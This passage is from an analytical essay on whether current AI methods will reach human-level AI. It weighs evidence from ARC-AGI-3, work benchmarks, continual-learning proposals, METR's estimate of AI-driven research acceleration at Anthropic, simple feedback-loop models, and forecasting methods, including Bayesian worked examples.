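GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered the puzzles but could hardly play the games. Some of the differences in the last column may come from the use of different harnesses, since ARC Prize does not list which one produced each score. A harness that Nvidia built let Claude Opus 5 complete every level, according to The Next Web. Even so, skill at inferring rules from fixed examples clearly did not bring skill at discovering rules through action.

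It is also unclear how much of the later improvement came from practice on similar games. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, believes OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on compute in 2025 to train models specifically for ARC-AGI-2. He called this "preemptive brute forcing" in remarks to Fast Company that appear in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. In February 2026 Chollet expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" and warned that scores would rise fast if companies targeted it, according to a reply to intenex on Hacker News. GPT-6 mastered it in about seven months. If developers trained models on thousands of similar games, the scores show that training on many environments works within one kind of task, but not that the skill extends to other kinds.

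Even if skill does transfer to these games, it might not extend to a job. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. One expert told Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other parts of human intelligence.

### Office work, computer use and robots

Astra's results on professional work were less impressive. The Next Web reported that it scored 61, the same as its predecessor, on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and is run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On long knowledge-work tasks it gained about 80 Elo points, so it should win about 61% of comparisons with the older model. It lost about as much on a test that weights tasks by their economic importance. It also got worse at banking support and at reasoning over long documents.

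These results count against the idea that a large gain in handling unfamiliar situations will spread evenly to other work. They fit Schulman's description of models that advance in some areas and remain held back in others. However, they cover only one model at one point in time, and capability as measured by Epoch AI's index continued to rise afterwards.

The growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete is stronger evidence for the optimists, because long tasks require a model to notice and correct its own errors. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's finding that the 50% time horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, about twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. But these are software tasks, where developers have good tests and identical copies to train on. The same trend in running a project or negotiating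 a contract would be much more informative. Wiblin reviewed the signs of acceleration earlier in 2026 and still found models struggling with complex real-world tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model in September as setting a new record in computer use. Patel had predicted this would happen once developers could make good copies of applications. If the copies explain the gain, it confirms his view that repetition matters but provides little evidence about transfer, because the model practiced computer use directly. An obscure application that nobody had copied would be a better test of transfer.

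The same problem is harder for robots. A robot can't make a thousand attempts in identical copies of a messy kitchen, and a simulated kitchen gets details such as friction and soft materials wrong. McGrew argues that language models give robots a head start, because they can turn a spoken instruction into a description of the task and already work with good vision systems. This is some transfer, but it mostly helps robots with knowing what to do, and much of the difficulty is in the movement itself. Robotics matters for human-level AI only if the definition includes physical work.

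### What the skeptics think is missing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks current AI lacks the ability to learn continually. He and Khurram Javed, cofounders of the company Oak Lab, explain their view in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything a model learns is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". The usual obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network learned earlier. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with the pair's methods. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

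The hypothesis is a good reason to expect a frozen model to go out of date. It is a weaker reason to think such a model can't reach human level, since people are also small compared with the world, and a model can take in new information during a session without changing its parameters. Patel replied to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitating human text and learning from experience are compatible. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilization to a dead end, and argued that human data can give a model the ability to learn from results. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton describes.

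Yann LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model learned largely from video. When he argued at Davos in January 2026 that language models lack one, no leading model could play ARC-AGI-3. Astra has since learned to predict the effects of its actions in unfamiliar games. In one maze, with access to a code interpreter, it wrote a program to model moving guards and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is strong evidence against the broad claim that language models can't build models of their surroundings. LeCun's narrower claim about the physical world is still open, because these games are discrete and fully predictable, unlike physical tasks such as washing dishes.

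Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the abstract for his workshop talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", and ARC Prize (2025) thought AGI still required new ideas. Astra then met the foundation's efficiency standard on the games in its test. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in September, in an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication. The foundation did not call Astra AGI, and had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. That position is consistent, but after Astra's result, the claim that AGI requires new ideas has less support than it had a year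 earlier.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist, thinks AI still needs explicit symbols, meaning rules and variables that a system manipulates as a programmer would. Astra wrote compact notation for the games, such as an ordered list of which mechanism to lengthen and which to shorten. According to gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, soon after the release Marcus acknowledged reports of a genuine advance and called Astra's use of symbolic world models "extraordinarily vindicating".

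The result weakens the case that current methods lack symbols, though Marcus may be right that symbols matter. Astra wrote this notation even in the standard harness, which gave it no code interpreter. If training leads a neural network to invent symbols when a task requires them, engineers don't have to build in a separate symbolic system. Such a system could still save money. For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program without a neural network that solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with a neural system, it scored about 32% on a different set, more than either system alone. The leading language models score above 90%.

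Marcus also objected when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived, replying that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). By November Marcus was writing mainly about reliability and money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he allows that models may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars going into them. Even if he is right, the methods behind these models could still lead to human-level AI later.

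In October 2026, Nathan Lambert expected models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, and the cost of AI to keep falling fast. But he didn't think this would make models "dramatically different in nature", and he thought they might not gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. He was skeptical of general superintelligence, but his forecast is compatible with some definitions of human-level AI, because a model could match people at most office work without being superhuman at any of it.

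### Long context as a substitute for learning

Current models begin each session with the same parameters, so they resemble a new employee, who often takes months to become useful. Brown illustrated the problem by asking Sequoia Capital whether a company would rather have the smartest person in history or someone who has worked there for 30 years.

Optimists reply that a model could keep its whole working history in its context, the text and images it can consult while answering. If six months of experience fit there, the model would not need to change its parameters. Memory can matter a great deal. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when it kept its earlier reasoning, with no change to its parameters.

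A job lasts much longer than those games. Six months of 40-hour weeks come to about 1,000 hours. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a recording of all that work would take about a billion. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, uses 320 kilobytes of memory for every token in context, so a billion tokens would need about 320 terabytes. The model's parameters take only 140 gigabytes. Text records would be far smaller than video, and newer designs compress the context, but memory use still grows with every day of work.

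Models can also write notes for themselves and discard the rest. Patel doubts that a model can learn a skill this way. He compares it to a series of students who each try the saxophone once and leave written advice for the next student. None of them would learn to play. The comparison fits physical skills and intuition better than knowledge such as who approves a budget, which people also pass on in writing.

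Amodei told Patel that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill on short tasks does not automatically extend to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. If Amodei is right about the cause, companies could fix the problem by training on longer contexts, at a higher cost. But that fix would be another case of models needing to practice something close to what they will later do.

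### Updates from deployment

Patel proposes letting models learn from the work they do after release. He estimates that 30–50% of a leading company's compute goes to serving users, and almost none of it improves the model. A model is exposed to the real mistakes and unwritten rules of a workplace only when people use it.

Companies already train models on data from their use, but in a limited way. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only whether users accept its edits. A single company's workflow produces far too little data for this kind of training.

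One proposed solution is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model works at a firm for a week and learns that large invoices need two approvals. It assigns a 95% probability to asking for the second approval when the week's records are in its context, but only 5% when they aren't. In training, the model attempts a task without the records, and its parameters are adjusted to move its probabilities for each token toward those it would give with the records. Nobody has to write a test for whether the task was done correctly, and the model gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. But the method can only teach what the model took from the records, including anything it misunderstood.

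A more speculative idea, which Patel calls dreaming, is for a model to build a simulation of its workplace and practice there. A system called EfficientZero does something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than an office. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice with the same practice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step.

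AI companies may not need continual learning if they release new models often enough. Lambert (2025), in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, predicted updates frequent enough to feel like continual learning. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026. Such updates can teach a model what many users have in common, but not the details specific to one firm.

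Patel thinks that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up and then absorb what it learned. He considers it an open question whether the companies' bet on training environments will succeed. Even if it fails, he thinks the training is valuable because it makes models competent enough to be sent out to gain experience. On this view, current methods are a necessary step toward human-level AI, and continual learning is the final step.

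### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect higher scores in mathematics and coding, so further records there will not settle the dispute. They disagree about how well AI will do at other kinds of work.

| Observation | If skill carries over widely | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of test that developers have not practiced for | Leading models soon do well without special training | Scores stay low until developers target the test |
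| Computer use in applications that nobody has copied | Nearly as good as in copied ones | A large and lasting gap |
| Professional work without an automatic check | Improves along with coding | Falls further behind coding |
| A model with fixed parameters after six months in one job | Keeps getting better at it | Remains at the level of a newcomer |
| A robot facing a new household task | Learns from a few demonstrations | Needs a large dataset for each task |

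Models tend to score low on a new test at first partly because its designers pick tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next, and models will probably do badly at first on whatever it publishes. A fairer test would draw tasks at random from real jobs before anyone had checked how well models do them.

In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, suggested looking for experiments whose results would differ depending on whether transfer is weak or strong. A company could take copies of one pretrained model and train each on a different number of environments (10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000), leaving out a whole field such as accounting. Every copy would get the same total compute, so that only the variety of environments changed. The company would then test each copy on accounting. If scores kept rising with variety, buying more environments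 would be a plausible route to general ability. If they leveled off at 1,000, even a trillion dollars' worth of environments would probably not produce the general agent the companies hope for.

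## Whether AI research done by AI can offset diminishing returns

AI research is one of the fields best suited to current methods. Much of it consists of writing code and running experiments that produce a score, so models can practice it much as they practice mathematics. Optimists therefore argue that even if today's models never learn to do every job, they might automate the research that finds a better method, which would lead indirectly to human-level AI. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

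Skeptics answer that research has diminishing returns too, because people make the easiest discoveries first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, provided the capacity to do that work grows faster than the work required. AI research is also limited by the compute needed to test ideas, so a million AI scientists sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

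### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and let R be all the research done so far. In suitable units, the model assumes

S = R^r,

so each doubling of R multiplies S by 2^r. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research proceeds twice as fast.

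Each doubling of R takes twice as much work as the one before. If S has more than doubled in the meantime, the AI researchers finish the next doubling sooner than the last, and progress speeds up. If S has less than doubled, they take longer. The threshold is therefore r = 1. The table shows one case above it and one below, assuming the first doubling of R takes a year.

| Doubling of research | Efficiency rises 2.5-fold each time (r = 1.32) | Efficiency rises 1.6-fold each time (r = 0.68) |
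|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 18.8 months |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 23.4 months |
| Total gain in efficiency | 39-fold in about 3 years | 6.6-fold in almost 6 years |

With 2.5-fold gains, the second doubling needs twice the work at 2.5 times the speed, so it takes 12 × 2/2.5 = 9.6 months. If the pattern in this column continued, efficiency would become infinite after five years, so the returns have to fall at some point. With 1.6-fold gains, progress still jumps when AI researchers take over from people, then gradually slows unless the company adds chips.

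The need for experiments raises the threshold. Suppose the speed of research is the square root of the product of researchers and experimental compute, so that both matter equally. With fixed chips, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency then speeds research up only 1.58-fold, and the second doubling takes 15.2 months instead of 9.6. Progress would accelerate only if each doubling of research more than quadrupled efficiency. But more efficient software can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which lowers the threshold, at least where results from small experiments hold for large models.

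Nobody knows r well enough to say which column is closer to the truth. In a 2025 model for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Across that range, doubling research might multiply efficiency by anything from 1.3 to 12. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are less reliable than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. One difficulty is that AI companies have expanded their research staff and compute at the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate in past records.

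### From faster coding to faster progress

In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is also only part of AI research. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that contribute to it, in six categories.

In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the figure would mean 2.8 times the output for a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, if the new code is as good as the old. The estimate comes from a standard economic formula, which gives √8. The same reasoning can be extended to overall progress, using the earlier estimates that each year training compute grows about fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third.

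| Stage | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Anthropic's figure, taken at face value | 8 times |
| A researcher's output | Coding was half of the job | 2.8 times |
| Finding better algorithms | Experiments matter as much as researchers, and compute for them does not grow any faster | 1.7 times |
| Overall progress | Algorithms supply 44% of progress and compute the rest | 1.3 times |

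The calculation leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding, so the true effect could be larger. But it shows that an eightfold increase in code can yield only a 30% increase in the pace of progress.

Surveys and experiments have not established how much more productive AI makes each person. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI tools had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Experiments would be more reliable than self-reports, but they have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its latest trial with software developers unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the trial underestimates the speed-up.

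### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Researchers can also skip these steps and measure the pace of progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

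METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

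When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Epoch AI's public index points to a similar number, since its best score rose about 19 points a year after GPT-5, compared with a trend of 14. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

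Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI had already found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which people developed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the new acceleration. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, though other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

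Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence against the skeptics, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its team had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Its public evidence supports some acceleration much better than it supports a twofold acceleration.

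Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR's estimate of a factor of two is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Compute also drives progress, so doubling the overall pace requires finding better algorithms perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labor, that takes the square of this number, or 4 to 9 times as much labor. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up is roughly 10 times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

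This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because researchers dispute how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic put its own productivity gain at around fourfold and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making staff 40 times as fast would much more than double progress. A 12-fold gain would be enough to double progress by Cotra's conversion but would fall well short by Anthropic's.

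### Tests of research skill

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Other tests from 2026 help explain this limit by showing that models have become very good at improving a score by experiment but remain poor at original research.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. At least two experts attempted each problem. Models and experts had the same budget of 40 hours on one GPU for each problem. They proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, and the same separate coding agent did the programming for all of them. The best human attempt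 at each problem was the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline's score with half the compute gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for the shortage of compute because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as running them on chips twice as fast.

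The quality of final results has improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are improving faster at reaching a good solution early than at finding a better final one. They also depend on having a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

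None of the 540 classified model solutions contained a component new to the literature. But neither did any of the human experts' solutions, most of which combined known techniques, so this is not a good test of whether models can invent a method.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional GPU time. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

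The agents proposed research directions similar to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, and it failed in much the same ways.

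Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already chosen their own approach to the question, knew that an AI had written the work. Newer models may also do better. Still, the AI showed poor judgment in spending half its budget on a paper that its own reviewers kept rejecting, and faster coding would not fix that. These results are compatible with METR's estimate because people at Anthropic still choose the problems and decide when to give up.

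### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that the process can sustain itself. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so, let alone to run away. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that large gains in coding lead to smaller gains in overall progress, and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace. Better AI may therefore be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

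*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an economic model published the same month, also concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. But its results suggest a much smaller gap. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's summary, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 17%, and the actual increase was about 9%. On those numbers, the loop would need to be 1.7 times stronger rather than 5 to 10 times.

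Cunningham and colleagues did not account for improvements in how experiments are chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn added their own measurements and found that the loop could sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions, but only in a company where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call this a naive extrapolation from problems that need only one GPU.

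Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, is the strongest reply. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still have supported the argument that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this argument hard to defend. Some specialists had also expected a much smaller speed-up, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

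But the pace could double even if the loop does not sustain itself. In the model above, progress jumps when AI takes over the research even if r is below 1, and slows down only later. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, but agrees that AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace, because discoveries get harder to make. A year of data from one company is too little to show whether the acceleration will last. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate through 2027 without faster growth in compute, Naam's estimate would be very hard to defend.

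However, reaching human-level AI does not require a self-sustaining loop. Even with 1.6-fold gains per doubling, software in the example becomes 6.6 times as efficient in six years with no new chips, and real companies keep buying chips. If human-level AI needs only more of the same progress, AI's help with research could bring it years closer.

If human-level AI needs a new idea, such as a way to learn continually, the kind of research AI can do matters more than its speed. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could keep improving on AI research benchmarks without getting better at broader work. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it cannot rule this out. Faster experiments would still help people test their own ideas for a new method, but people would have to keep supplying those ideas until models do much better on open-ended projects like those Kirgis and colleagues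 set.

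## How forecasters weigh trends, past slowdowns and expert opinion

Nobody can measure how far current methods are from human-level AI, so forecasters estimate it indirectly by extending trends, looking at how similar cases turned out, modeling the inputs to progress, or pooling expert opinions. These methods differ greatly in how they account for a possible slowdown. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they were mostly predicting test scores, which are limited evidence about human-level AI.

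### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to extend the trend in past results. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. Models will reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028 if the time horizon doubles every four months, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven.

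The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But an error that large equals about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would move the forecast by about five months.

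Extrapolating a trend assumes no slowdown unless the forecaster adds one. As an extreme example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The project gives this method some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually plateaued.

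### Starting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The share of those cases that slowed becomes the first estimate of the chance of a slowdown. Rule-based translation, pretraining and the four other AI methods discussed earlier all slowed, so the estimated chance that a method will slow is near 100%. But because progress later resumed in all six areas, the same cases put the chance that AI will stall for good near zero.

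Past cases can also suggest when a slowdown will come. Suppose AI methods improve quickly for ten years on average, with a 10% chance of slowing each year. The chance that a method starts to slow within its first three years is then 27% (1 − 0.9³). If the average is five years, with a 20% chance each year, it is 49%. Six cases, picked partly because they are famous, are not enough to determine which average is right.

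### Modeling the inputs

Forecasters can also predict the growth of something that drives AI progress, such as compute, and estimate progress from that. Early versions compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on when computers would match the number of operations the brain performs per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record, but the record is good only if AGI arrives roughly when Kurzweil and Legg expected.

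Newer models also account for improvements in algorithms and for AI's own help with research. They can predict a slowdown before it appears in the results if investment or chip production starts to grow more slowly, and they project faster progress if AI takes over more of the research. Their weakness is that updating the inputs can shift their forecasts by a decade. Tom Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

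A model can also leave out something important. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project routinely forecasts later dates than the project's model produces, to allow for unknown mistakes and for a shortage of training data, which the model does not represent separately.

### Pooling opinions

A pooled forecast includes each expert's view of a possible slowdown but doesn't show what those views are. A median date of 2050 could come from people who expect a plateau or from people who expect steady progress but think there is a long way to go. Pooling cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share, such as a common belief that the fast progress since 2024 would not last.

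Combining the answers also takes judgment. Adamczewski explains that an analyst has to fit a curve to the few numbers each expert gives and then merge the curves, and that there are several reasonable ways to do both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

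Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed all these methods for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that surveys, prediction markets and compute models had all moved toward earlier dates, and they treated this agreement as stronger evidence than any one method provides. But the methods are not fully independent. Experts and traders see the same new models whose scores analysts use to draw trend lines, so part of the agreement comes from counting the same evidence several times.

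### A worked update

Forecasters can combine a base rate with new evidence by using Bayes' rule. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a plateau has begun, meaning that yearly gains have fallen well below their recent trend. A leading company then releases a disappointing model. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.6 if a plateau has begun and 0.3 if it hasn't, since companies also release weak models in good years. The chance of a plateau becomes

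(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 = 46%.

Over the next year, progress stays on trend. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.2 under a plateau and 0.8 otherwise, so the chance falls to

(0.46 × 0.2) / (0.46 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.8) = about 18%.

The good year outweighs the bad model because it changes the odds by a factor of four, while the bad model changes them by a factor of two. The starting estimate still matters a lot.

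| Starting chance of a plateau | After the disappointing model | After a year on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 30% | 46% | 18% |
| 60% | 75% | 43% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% |

Two people can therefore see the same events, agree on what each event means, and reach probabilities of 5% and 67%. The final figure of 18% covers only a plateau that had already begun when the forecaster first considered the question. If a new plateau has a 10% chance of starting in the following year, the 18% goes back up to 26%.

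Counting related signals as if they were independent can cause even larger errors. Suppose the disappointing model does badly on a coding test and a mathematics test, and a newspaper reports that the company's staff are unhappy with it. A forecaster who doubles the odds of a plateau for each signal goes from 30% to 77%. But one weak model explains all three signals, so the forecast should stay close to the 46% that a single doubling gives. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by asking how likely each signal was given the earlier ones. Once the scores are out, unhappy staff are likely whether or not there is a plateau. If their probability is 0.9 with a plateau and 0.8 without one, the news story raises the forecast only from 46% to 49%.

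Optimists can make the same mistake. If three tests stay on trend for a year and a forecaster cuts the odds by a factor of four for each, a probability of 46% drops to about 1%. Cutting the odds only once gives 18%, which is much closer to the truth because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made similar updates. After GPT-5 came out in 2025 without the unusually fast progress Greenblatt had thought plausible, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that AI would probably need a large breakthrough to fully automate AI research before 2028. In 2026 Greenblatt moved back toward expecting faster progress. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to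 be about 4 times as long as those on METR's tests, but they were about 20 times as long.

### How forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

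The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The specialists gave 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. Multiplying each group's probabilities together makes the specialists look 17 times better, but that exaggerates the difference because the same advance in language models raised all three scores.

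A few years later, a more optimistic group predicted AI test scores well. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly its own followers, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
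| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so later respondents knew of the model's big jump on FrontierMath. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made its forecasts months after that announcement, and most of its members still expected a FrontierMath score below 32% by the end of 2026.

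Benjamin Todd, the panelist who forecast 32%, scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, close to the 97% that Todd had expected in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and anyone who interpreted their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

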